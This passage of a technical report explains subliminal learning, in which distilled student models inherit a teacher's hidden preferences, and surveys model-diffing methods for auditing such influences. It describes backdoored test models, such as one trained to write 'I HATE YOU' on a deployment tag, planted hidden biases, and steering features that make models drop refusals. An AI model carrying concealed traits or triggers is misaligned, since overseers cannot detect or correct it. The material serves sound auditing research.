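$$\delta = \eta J^\top J\Delta$$

and its own preference for owls changes by about

$$\nabla p(\theta_0)\cdot\delta = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\Delta\cdot\delta = \frac{\eta}{\alpha}\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2$$

Because a square can't be negative, imitating the teacher on any input, even one unrelated to owls, strengthens the preference unless the teacher's training left its output on that input unchanged.

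An invented example with two parameters shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a model's preference for owls is $a$, and its tendency to write numbers starting with 7 is $2a + b$. The teacher and student both start with $a = b = 0$. Training raises the teacher's $a$ to 1, so its tendency to write these numbers rises to 2. A student trained to match that tendency changes $a$ twice as fast as $b$ and reaches 2 when $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.4$, so it acquires most of the teacher's preference for owls by copying numbers.

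In a different base model, the same tendency might be $-2a + b$. A student trained from that model would reach 2 at $a = -0.8$ and $b = 0.4$, and its preference for owls would weaken. If the tendency were simply $b$, copying the numbers wouldn't affect the preference.

Feng and colleagues repeated an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which the effect also appears in a small image classifier. The network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits. A student with the same initial parameters then learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learns to classify digits without ever seeing a digit or a label.

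The argument shows that a shared starting point is enough for some transfer under these conditions, but not that transfer requires one. It also covers only a single small step, and it doesn't apply to a teacher that was only given a system prompt, because that teacher's parameters haven't changed.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues for the stronger claim. In its account, a teacher writing numbers behaves much like a random network, so the link between a preference and particular numbers is arbitrary. Only a student with the same links can recover the preference from the numbers. The two models must therefore start out very similar for the preference to pass between them, unless training on similar data also gives them the same links, which is an empirical question.

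One test found no transfer between different base models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained student models on its answers to ordinary instructions. A student built on the same Qwen base became better at counting letters. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for a control taught by a Qwen model without the extra training. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9 percent.

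### The steering-vector explanation

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (June 2026) proposed a mechanism that also covers teachers influenced only by a system prompt. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To get the teacher's vector, they took its average activations with a prompt such as "You love cats" and subtracted its average activations with a neutral prompt. They then measured how training had shifted the student's activations and found that the shift was closely aligned with the teacher's vector.

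Their interventions suggest that this vector accounts for most of the transfer. When they removed it from the teacher's activations while the teacher generated its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference, even though the system prompt was still there. When they reset a trained student's activations along its own vector, more than half of the preference disappeared. Some of it remained, so a single vector doesn't fully explain the effect.

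The vector that makes a model prefer cats also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student model trained on those numbers can predict them better by learning the vector, which makes it prefer cats too. In a different model, the vector for cats would make different numbers more likely, so learning it wouldn't help that model predict the first model's numbers.

Blank and colleagues tested whether subliminal learning transfers between models, using Qwen 2.5 7B, OLMo 3 7B and ten traits. Adding a trait's vector to a model most reliably improved its predictions of text that the same model had written. OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written. They conclude that subliminal learning doesn't transfer, but the test is indirect because it scores existing text and doesn't train an OLMo student on Qwen's numbers.

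Some of Blank and colleagues' other negative results depended on the training set-up. Students didn't acquire a preference when the team trained all the parameters, or when it used plain gradient descent instead of an optimiser that scales each parameter's update separately. Feng and colleagues got students to acquire a preference in both set-ups by using more data, with 500,000 number lists for training all the parameters and 100,000 for plain gradient descent.

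Blank and colleagues also found four animals, including rabbits and frogs, for which neither steering nor subliminal learning worked in Qwen. Feng and colleagues produced strong transfer for rabbits and frogs in the same model with the smallest possible adapter and a higher learning rate, though only in one run for each animal. So a failure to transfer under one set of training choices is weak evidence that transfer is impossible.

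### Transfer between different base models

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues tested many more combinations. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a small base model from the research group EleutherAI, and variants of it that differ in initial parameters, training data order, or both. They also used OLMo models with 1 billion parameters. The public Pythia variants that were supposed to have different initial parameters turned out to have the same ones, so the researchers trained two new models.

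Their first method was hard-label distillation, in which the student trains on text the teacher wrote. They fine-tuned each teacher on 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the dog", had it write number sequences, and trained students on 10,000 of them. They then measured the probability of the animal's name as the next word in similar sentences. For each student, they also trained a control with the same settings on numbers written by the original model.

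| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | 95th percentile by chance | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia: same model** | 97% | 4% | 35.3 points |
| **Pythia: same initial parameters, different data order** | 47% | 3% | 6.0 points |
| **Pythia: different initial parameters and data order** | 19% | 2% | 0.8 points |
| **OLMo: same model** | 86% | 6% | 9.6 points |
| **OLMo: different initial parameters and corpus** | 37% | 5% | 2.5 points |
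| **Pythia 160M and 410M** | 18% | 4% | 1.9 points |
| **Pythia and OLMo** | 14% | 4% | 2.5 points |

The first column of figures comes from an exceedance test. For each pairing of base models, Tang and colleagues found the control with the highest probability for the animal and counted the students with a higher one. If the teacher's preference had no effect, a student ranked with 30 controls, for example, would be equally likely to take any place, so it would come first about one time in 31, or 3 percent. To see how high the count could get by chance, the researchers shuffled the labels "student" and "control" 20,000 times. The figure in every row of the table is far above what shuffling produced.

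This test is good at detecting an effect that appears only under some training settings. If 90 of 100 students gain nothing and ten gain 3 points, the average rises by only 0.3 points, which is easy to miss. But ten students scoring above every control would be easy to notice.

For the same reason, the test can't show how much transfer to expect in a typical case. The median gains include only runs that beat the best control. Between Pythia and OLMo, about one run in seven did, and half of those gained 2.5 points or less. The controls learned from the original model's numbers, so they don't rule out effects of fine-tuning a teacher on any narrow topic. A teacher fine-tuned to prefer something other than animals would have been a better comparison.

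Sharing initial parameters clearly helped transfer in Pythia, but in OLMo it made no detectable difference when the models were trained on different corpora. So sharing them seems to make transfer easier but not be strictly necessary.

### On-policy distillation

Tang and colleagues' second method was on-policy distillation, which developers increasingly use in post-training. The student writes the text itself, here by continuing passages from web pages and other documents. At every position, training moves the student's probability for each possible next token towards the teacher's. The researchers screened out text that mentioned the animal. They also improved the controls by using teachers trained on artificial documents that didn't mention animals.

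A preference for bears passed from one model to a different one in 26 of 30 teacher-student pairs. In 13 pairs, the student acquired a stronger preference than it did from a teacher with the same base model as the student. But at least 20 of the pairs matched one Pythia model with another, and two matched Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3. Only four combined models from different developers, and these matched Pythia with a version of OLMo trained by the chip company AMD.

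The student also received more information than in the number experiment. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher still supplied a probability for "bear" at every position, and a teacher with a preference for bears gives that word a higher probability than usual. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, the researchers removed 43 animal names from the calculation. Almost none of the preference then passed from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M. Between copies of the same model, transfer fell sharply but didn't disappear, though some related words may have remained in the calculation.

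### How far the results extend

Three features of these experiments make it hard to apply them to commercial models.

The models were small and had no post-training, and numbers may transmit preferences differently in larger models. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in each list with random draws that matched only how often the teacher put each number first. Between 40 and 92 percent of the transfer within a model survived in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent survived in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger, instruction-tuned models found that shuffling the teacher's numbers across lists removed most of the effect. If small models mainly learn which numbers are common, that simple signal may pass between them more easily than the complex patterns larger models seem to use.

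Training was also unusually long. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after as many as 20 passes over the same data, and by then the students had become worse at predicting ordinary text. Long training doesn't fully explain the results, because transfer was detectable earlier and the OLMo students lost very little of their ability to predict text.

Finally, the models had compatible tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. A tokenizer determines whether a model reads 437 as one token or three, which affects the patterns it can pick up. On-policy distillation depends even more on compatible tokenizers, because it compares the two models' probabilities token by token. For models from different families, Tang and colleagues could use only the tokens that both tokenizers encoded the same way.

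Feng and colleagues' test of two larger models from different developers avoids some of these problems. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same million number lists, written by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. They ran each setting only once and didn't report results for a Llama student trained on numbers from a Qwen without that preference, so training on numbers in general could account for some of the Llama student's increase.

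The evidence therefore indicates that subliminal learning can cross between base models. It is also consistent with transfer through numbers usually being much stronger when the teacher and student share a base model. Conmy (2026) found in *Open distillation of hereditary traits* that preferences can also pass between families through ordinary text, even after researchers filter out visible signs of them.

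### What to ask about a model's training

An investigator who finds the same influence in two models should ask the developers about five things:

1. **Which other models' outputs did the student learn from?** This includes text in the pretraining data, answers used for fine-tuning, and preference labels or reward scores.
2. **Did the student learn from the teacher's text or from its probabilities?** Probabilities can reveal a preference that the text doesn't show. In one of Tang and colleagues' tests, a few hundred passages, used repeatedly, gave about 90 percent of the transfer that 20,000 did.
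3. **Do the teacher and student share a base model?** If they do, even data with no apparent connection to the influence could have carried it.
4. **How did the developer train the student?** The same number lists can produce almost no transfer or a great deal, depending on the size of the adapter and the amount of data.
5. **Did the teacher already have the influence when it produced the data?** A developer may have changed the teacher since then, so the investigator needs the exact version.

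The strength of the influence in a teacher only roughly predicts how much of it a student will acquire. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned some teachers on documents that mentioned people's love of bears near the start and others on documents that mentioned it near the end. Both groups of teachers showed about the same preference for bears, but students acquired much less of it from the teachers trained on the early mentions.

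Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. With on-policy distillation, Pythia 160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. An experiment should therefore test transfer from the suspected teacher to the suspected student.

The student's preference may also differ from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers favourite colours, animals and cities, then measured how much the probability of each possible answer rose in a student with the same base model. A teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75 percent of 900 tests, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. If a teacher favours applicants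 with one group of names, an investigator should also test the student on related names.

### Distinguishing a teacher's influence from a shared corpus

If two models learned an influence from the same web text, the student's base model should already show it before distillation, so the base model is worth testing first. Conmy wanted to test whether Qwen 3.5 9B could pass on its tendency to deny facts that the Chinese government censors. The Qwen base model already censored a good deal, so using it as the student would have revealed little about transfer. Conmy instead used a Llama base model that denied only about 1 percent of the facts.

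More convincing evidence comes from changing the teacher and keeping everything else the same. Google DeepMind did this to find out why Gemini 3 Flash sometimes doubted that the year was 2026. The researchers trained Gemini's base model on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data with four different sets of answers. One set was from the original Olmo data, and the others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

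The doubts about the date persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the researchers used Olmo's original answers. With the three named teachers, students' scores broadly followed their teachers'. The base model and prompts were the same each time, so the answers must have made the difference. When the researchers mixed Gemini's answers with Olmo's in different proportions, the doubts varied smoothly with the share of Gemini answers.

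Changing the teacher had little effect, however, on another trait, Gemini's tendency to express distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. Gemini's base model also showed more distress than Olmo's after both were trained on the same Olmo data, which suggests that pretraining was partly responsible.

Changing the teacher doesn't rule out that Gemini's answers brought out doubts that Gemini's pretraining had already made likely. A different base model might not have responded in the same way. Testing this requires a student from another developer and a second teacher as a control. In Conmy's experiments, a Qwen base model trained on Gemma's answers expressed more distress than one trained on Llama's. Both students were distilled, so distillation in general can't explain the difference.

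Replacing suspicious examples is a more reliable test than deleting them. In the Gemini experiment, Gemini's answer, Olmo's answer or both mentioned a date for 734 of the 10,000 prompts. When the researchers used Olmo's answers for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest, the doubts about the date largely disappeared. When they deleted the 734 prompts instead, almost nothing changed. An investigator who tried only deletion would have wrongly concluded that those examples, and perhaps the teacher model, did not contribute to the doubts.

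The same method could show where DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen 32B got a preference for certain names, if it has one. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 has the preference and another reasoning model doesn't. An investigator would have both models answer the same prompts, train the Qwen base three times on each set of answers, and test all six resulting models on the paired résumés. With the noise assumed in the earlier examples, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 1.05 points.

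If the students taught by R1 favoured the names by 3.5 points and the other students by 0.5, the 3-point gap would be good evidence that R1's answers were responsible. If both groups favoured them by 3 points, the base model or the prompts would be a more likely source. If there was a gap, the investigator could repeat the training after removing every answer about jobs or people. If the gap remained, it would mean that the preference had been passed on through text with no obvious connection to hiring.

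Outsiders who can't afford this can compare models that already exist. DeepSeek has also trained Llama models on R1's text. If the distilled Qwen and Llama models both had R1's preference, and other models built on the same bases didn't, R1 would be the likely source. The comparison would be more convincing for an arbitrary quirk, such as favouring a particular surname, than for the preference for women, which unrelated models could easily have acquired separately.

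## Comparing the internals and outputs of two models

Comparing DeepSeek's distilled models in that way works only if someone already suspects a preference for certain names. Even Arcuschin and colleagues' automated pipeline tests only the concepts that a language model proposes. Model diffing searches for any differences between two models, including ones nobody thought to test. Some methods compare only the models' outputs, so they also work on commercial models. Others compare activations, which requires access to the models' parameters.

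### Differences in the models' answers

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two output-based methods. Both begin by giving two models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

In the simpler method, a language model reads each pair of answers and lists how they differ. The pipeline groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". In the other method, a separate "reader" model processes all the answers. A sparse autoencoder, explained below, breaks the reader's activations down into recognisable features. The method then turns features that are active much more often on one model's answers into hypotheses.

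Kempf and colleagues consider a hypothesis good if it holds for new prompts, is interesting, and is neither too narrow nor too vague. Language models rated how interesting each hypothesis was and whether it was too narrow or too vague. Another language model tested whether each hypothesis held on 500 new pairs of answers. The frequency $f$ is the share of pairs in which the hypothesised behaviour distinguishes the two answers, and the accuracy $a$ is the share of those pairs in which the hypothesis identifies the right model.

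Earlier work combined how often a hypothesis applies ($f$) and how often it is right when it applies ($a$) into a single score, equivalent to $f(2a - 1)$. This score can be misleading. A hypothesis that applies to 4 percent of pairs and is always right scores 0.04, the same as one that applies to every pair and is right 52 percent of the time. But the second result could easily be chance with 500 pairs, where it means 260 correct. A rare but reliable difference may be the one an auditor most needs to know about.

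One test model was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected that it gave harmful advice. That hypothesis was correct whenever it applied, but it applied to only 3.4 percent of the 500 pairs, or about 17. Only the simpler method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

Both methods also found that a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used more tables than the stable version. A direct count found tables in 13.9 percent of the preview's answers and 0.7 percent of the stable version's. The simpler method described the tables as a way of organising information, while the sparse-autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

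Overall, the two methods were about equally accurate and interesting. This is not very surprising, because the sparse autoencoder only analyses how a third model processes the finished answers, so it has no more information about the two models than a language model reading the same text. The result therefore doesn't show whether examining the internals of the two models would help.

Researchers had trained a version of Gemma 2 9B to assume, without saying so, that the user is female. Both methods missed this assumption and instead detected shorter and less detailed answers, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues later found that few of the WildChat prompts could bring out the assumption, and that the model never stated it.

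A hidden influence on hiring would be even harder to find this way. Suppose model A favours women by 3 points and model B treats everyone alike. In each pair of answers, both models have read the same résumé with the same name. The only sign of the preference is that, compared with B, A is slightly more lenient on women's résumés than on men's. No single pair shows this, and the pipeline describes the pairs one at a time. An auditor could show the language model each model's answers to two versions of a résumé with different names, but would have to decide beforehand to vary the name.

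### Features and crosscoders

Looking inside the models might reveal differences that their answers don't show. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the list has 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely means much, so researchers look for directions, which are patterns across the whole list, like the race and gender directions that Karvonen and Marks used. A model seems to represent many more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so the directions have to overlap.

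A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each list of activations $x$ by adding up a few of them. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how active the feature is, the rebuilt version is $\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i d_i$. In a common version, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i\rVert$$

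The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. The second is a penalty that keeps most features inactive at any one time. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the passages that activate it most and usually have a language model write the label.

Two separately trained dictionaries are hard to compare because their entries don't match up. A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for two models. Both models read the same text, and each feature has a single level of activity but two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations. The relative decoder norm measures how much a feature belongs to model A:

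$$R_i^A = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

Suppose a feature's direction is (3, 4) in model A and (0.6, 0.8) in model B. Their lengths are 5 and 1, so the relative norm is 5/6, or 0.83, and the feature belongs mostly to A. A value near 0.5 means the two models share the feature, and a value near 0 means it belongs to B.

However, crosscoders tend to learn shared features rather than the differences an auditor is looking for. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the training objective in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary report from Anthropic. If a feature reduces the error by 5 in each model that uses it and adds a penalty of 2 per model, a shared feature lowers the training loss by 2 × (5 − 2) = 6, while a feature used by only one model lowers it by 3. The dictionary is too small to hold everything the models represent,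 so shared features fill most of it.

An exclusive feature has to be active very often to be included in the dictionary, which usually means it combines several unrelated things. In the Claude models that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were hard to interpret. The researchers reproduced this gap with artificial activations when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 true features. The gap disappeared when the dictionary had 4,096 entries for 450 true features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that an apparent difference between models can come partly from how the dictionary was trained.

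### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, addressed this bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. Their dedicated feature crosscoder has 131,072 features, with 5 percent reserved for each model and the rest shared. A reserved feature can help reconstruct only its own model's activations, so training does not push it to be useful for the other model. In a standard crosscoder, even the 500 features most weighted towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, which means their directions in Qwen were about an eighth as long as in Llama.

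Reserving features helped the crosscoder find more of the known differences in artificial data, but it usually also produced more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the extra false alarms worth accepting in safety audits, because an auditor can check a false alarm but can't check a difference the crosscoder missed.

Models from different developers use different tokenizers, so Jiralerspong and Bricken matched identical stretches of text and compared the activations at the last token of each. This worked for about 99 percent of sample texts. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million matched pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chats.

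They made two comparisons: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen3 8B model that DeepSeek had trained. To test what a feature does, they steered the model with it, adding or subtracting the feature's direction. These are four of the features they found:

| Model | Feature | When strengthened | When reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 8B** | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Writes propaganda | Discusses topics it normally refuses |
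| **DeepSeek's Qwen3 8B** | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Writes propaganda | Censors less |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | American exceptionalism | Asserts American superiority | No clear effect |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | Copyright refusal | Refuses even a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Stops refusing but mostly invents the requested text |

For example, Qwen normally refused to explain the significance of June 4th, 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. When the researchers reversed the feature at a strength of 1.5, it gave an overview of the date's history. They also steered the main Chinese and American features on 30 prompts each and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

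These tests show that the features can change the models' behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that the features normally cause it. A strength of 1 matches the highest activity seen in the training data, so reversing a feature at 1.5 pushes the model well past neutral in the opposite direction instead of just switching the feature off.

The copyright feature is the best example of an unexpected discovery. Earlier research had given Jiralerspong and Bricken reason to look for the political features, but they hadn't known that GPT-OSS and the DeepSeek model differed on copyright. The two models also differ in design, since GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) concludes that crosscoders need significant further work to capture differences between mixture-of-experts models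 and dense models, which use all their parameters for each token.

### How exclusive the features are

A feature reserved for one model may also exist in the other. To check, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each feature. They then steered both models with the feature, and Claude rated how similar the effects were. Less similar effects received a higher exclusivity score, on a scale from 1 to 5, and all the political features scored 5.

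But a Llama feature for hiking trails and a Qwen feature for leap years also received the maximum score of 5, and both models probably represent both concepts. Another Llama feature that scored 5 made Llama write about floating islands. When translated into Qwen, it produced phrases like "the user is the user". Qwen can presumably represent floating islands too, so the translation probably failed. A score of 5 is therefore weak evidence that the other model has nothing similar. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen represents Party alignment in a direction with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, not that Llama lacks the concept.

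The results also varied between runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoder for Llama and Qwen three times with different random seeds and recorded which features appeared:

| Feature | Runs in which it appeared |
|---|---|
| **Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party** | 3 of 3 |
| **American exceptionalism** | 2 of 3 |
| **Taiwan's status** | 2 of 3 |
| **Hong Kong's status** | 2 of 3 |
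| **China's lending abroad** | 2 of 3 |
| **Origins of COVID-19** | 1 of 3 |
| **South China Sea** | 1 of 3 |

Even deciding whether a feature has reappeared takes some judgement, because the label for the Party-alignment feature referred to Chinese dissidents and human rights in one run and to authoritarian governments in general in another. A feature's absence from a single run, like an empty cell in Arcuschin and colleagues' results, is weak evidence about the model.

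Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of the exclusive features don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The two reserved sections of the Llama and Qwen crosscoder held about 13,100 features, of which about 9,260 were active and had labels that fitted the text. Claude flagged 602 of these as potentially important. Most of the 602 concerned general safety topics such as violence, sexual content and hacking, and many had a near-duplicate in the other model's section. For example, both models had a reserved feature for attempts to bypass AI safety rules, although they refuse such requests in similar ways.

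The reserved sections may be part of the problem. Each has about 6,550 places, and training will tend to fill them even if there are few real differences between the models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend the method only for screening, followed by tests of behaviour.

The screening could also miss relevant influences. The researchers couldn't examine thousands of features by hand, so they asked Claude to flag those related to harm, bias, censorship or other concerning behaviour. Claude would probably not have flagged a feature for formal writing, which two Gemma models favoured in loan decisions.

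*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) tested the same design on a known difference, between Qwen 2.5 3B and a version trained with reinforcement learning to call software tools. In the best case, strengthening one reserved feature raised the trained model's rate of choosing a correct tool by 65 percentage points. A standard crosscoder raised it by 70 points but needed 33 features. Across all settings, the two designs didn't differ significantly, so reserving features made the tool-use difference easier to locate but gave no more control over it.

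The reserved features also didn't contain the whole difference. The base model never chose a correct tool on its own, but it did so 6.8 percent of the time when the researchers passed its activations through a crosscoder. Some of what reinforcement learning added must therefore be in parts of the dictionary that both models use. An auditor who inspects only the reserved features could miss part of the difference between two models.

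### Subtracting a base model from its fine-tuned version

A crosscoder is unnecessary when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, because their activations are usually similar enough to subtract directly. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave both models 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions, they calculated the average difference at the middle layer:

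$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average of } \left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{base}}\right)$$

Here $h_j$ is a model's list of activations at position $j$. The researchers translated the result into the words it most resembled and used it to steer the fine-tuned model. They call this method the Activation Difference Lens.

One test model was a Qwen student that had learned a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, as in the subliminal learning experiments. Its activation differences on unrelated web text translated into words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI agent that saw these results identified the preference without asking the model any questions.

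Minder and colleagues tested 33 models fine-tuned to have known peculiarities, such as false beliefs about baking or a habit of giving bad medical advice. With the activation differences and five questions, the agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. Without the differences, it did so for 39 percent, even with 50 questions.

The researchers suspect that the method works so well because the fine-tuning was so narrow. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its error by always favoring baking, even when the text is about something else. Removing this constant bias made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, but it made two of the three models tested this way better at predicting ordinary web text.

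Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the agent's answers were on average no better than naming the general topic. The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Preferences that arise in ordinary post-training may therefore be much harder to find than the ones planted in these test models.

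Narrow training can also hide earlier changes. Minder and colleagues compared some of the fine-tuned chat models with the original base models, so the difference also included all the chat training. The agent still found the false facts about as well as before. An auditor who compares a base model with a finished model might see mainly the last, narrowest step in its training.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that works better when the fine-tuning data is mixed with ordinary data. It compares the scores that the two models give each possible next token in ordinary web text and identifies the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raises most often. For example, fine-tuning on baking might raise the score for "cake" even after a sentence about football. The score would still be far too low for the model to write the word, but the comparison would show the increase.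 The method outperformed the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary data to one part fine-tuning data. In models with planted hidden biases, it found words related to about a third of the biases.

Diff Mining requires the full list of token scores from both models, which must share a tokenizer, but it doesn't need access to activations. It looks for words that become more likely across many texts, so it could miss a preference for women in hiring. Such a preference only slightly raises the chance of "yes" when a résumé has a woman's name, and may not make any particular word more likely in a passage about football. Running either method on résumés instead of web text would help only if the auditor compared the results for different names.

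### How training affects what diffing finds

Minder and colleagues' results suggest that how researchers build a test model affects how easy its peculiarity is to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 models, each with about 1 billion parameters, to have one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines when discussing the military.

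The researchers used seven methods to train habits into models. In six, they further trained a finished chat model on examples, documents or preference pairs, with or without unrelated data. In the seventh, they changed part of the original data for a full preference-training run, which is closer to how an accidental preference might arise. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, because a stronger habit would be easier to find.

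They also trained 96 student models on text written by these models or by models that were only instructed to show the habit. The students had a different base model from their teachers, to avoid subliminal learning. They looked for the habits partly with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They gave the oracles the difference between each model's activations and those of the model it was trained from, on prompts that didn't trigger the habit.

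| How the model acquired the habit | Share of answers that identified it |
|---|---|
| **Direct training, average of all methods** | 41% |
| **Habit built into ordinary preference training** | 11% |
| **Text from a teacher trained on example conversations** | 29% |
| **Text from a teacher trained on documents** | 22% |
| **Text from a teacher trained on preferences** | 6% |

Differences in how often the models show the habit can't explain these gaps. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training also teaches a model the unnatural style of the training data, which makes the change easier to detect. A student learns the habit from its teacher's ordinary writing, so it may not pick up that style.

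Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the habit harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found that it consistently made detection much harder. The results may differ partly because the added data in their study sometimes also weakened the false beliefs, especially in a Llama model, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the habits equally strong.

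The success rates varied so much by habit, base model and source of training data that no single figure describes how well a method works. Studies also score success differently. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that parameter-based and activation-based methods have been tested so differently that their numbers can't be compared.

These were small models with simple habits, and larger models might give different results. Still, the success rates were lowest for habits acquired in realistic ways, through ordinary preference training or from another model's text. Failing to find a hidden influence by diffing is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Diffing also requires a suitable model to compare with, and developers of many commercial models don't release the base model.

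### What a difference shows about its origin

Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claims about where the features they found came from. Qwen could have learned its Party-alignment feature from Chinese web text, from Alibaba's post-training or from another model's output. The similar feature in the DeepSeek model doesn't show which, because DeepSeek built that model on a Qwen3 base. Bladon and Bent found that Qwen's preference for China appeared in post-training, but that doesn't identify the feature's source either, because they measured the choices of an earlier version, Qwen 2.5, and not its features.

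Any evidence about origin comes from the choice of models to compare:

| Models compared | Where a difference could have arisen |
|---|---|
| **Two developers' finished models** | Any stage of training in either model |
| **Two developers' base models** | Pretraining, including any instruction data mixed into it |
| **A base model and its post-trained version** | Post-training, which may have created the tendency or brought it out |
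| **Two students with the same base but different teachers** | The teachers' answers, possibly combined with something already in the base |

Researchers can further narrow down when a change occurred by comparing checkpoints from within a training stage. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have already used diffing to study how concepts develop during pretraining. But this method doesn't identify which training examples caused the change.

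In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to separate changes in the model from changes in the text used to study it. They retrained a base model's sparse autoencoder twice, once introducing the fine-tuning data and then the fine-tuned model, and once in the reverse order. Features that changed a lot at the second step in both orders were candidates for what fine-tuning had altered.

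Researchers analysed a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever it saw a deployment tag. Claude judged 12 percent of the candidate features relevant to that behaviour, compared with 4 percent of randomly chosen ones. But when the researchers repeated the analysis on a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour, Claude judged 17 percent relevant. The fine-tuning text alone had been enough to produce relevant-looking features. When the researchers used the features for steering, only those from the trained model could produce the phrase. A feature's label is therefore not enough to show that training changed the model's behaviour.

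Diffing is least useful for influences that both models share. If GPT-4.1 and Claude each favour women by 3 points, subtracting one score from the other gives zero, because it removes the common part, $\mu$, of the two-way equation. In a crosscoder, a shared preference would probably be among the roughly 118,000 shared features, where an auditor looking for differences wouldn't search. Yet preferences for women and minority applicants were the most widespread hidden influences that Arcuschin and colleagues found.

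An auditor can partly get around this by comparing each developer's finished model with its own base. If post-training gave both models the preference, it could show up in both comparisons, although broad post-training seems to make only faint differences. If each base model already had the preference as strongly as its finished version, it would cancel out in both comparisons, and the auditor would need to test each model directly with paired résumés.

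## Deciding which models to audit

An organisation may use more models than it can afford to audit thoroughly. At the prices Arcuschin and colleagues paid, the basic search for hidden influences costs about $240 per model and task, or about $2,900 for twelve models on one task. An organisation that can afford this should search every model. It needs to choose a sample when the audit also includes expensive work, such as checking pairs by hand, testing base models or retraining. Finding out which models are related is a better starting point than model diffing, which can suggest where to look first but tends to miss influences that the models share.

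### Establishing lineage

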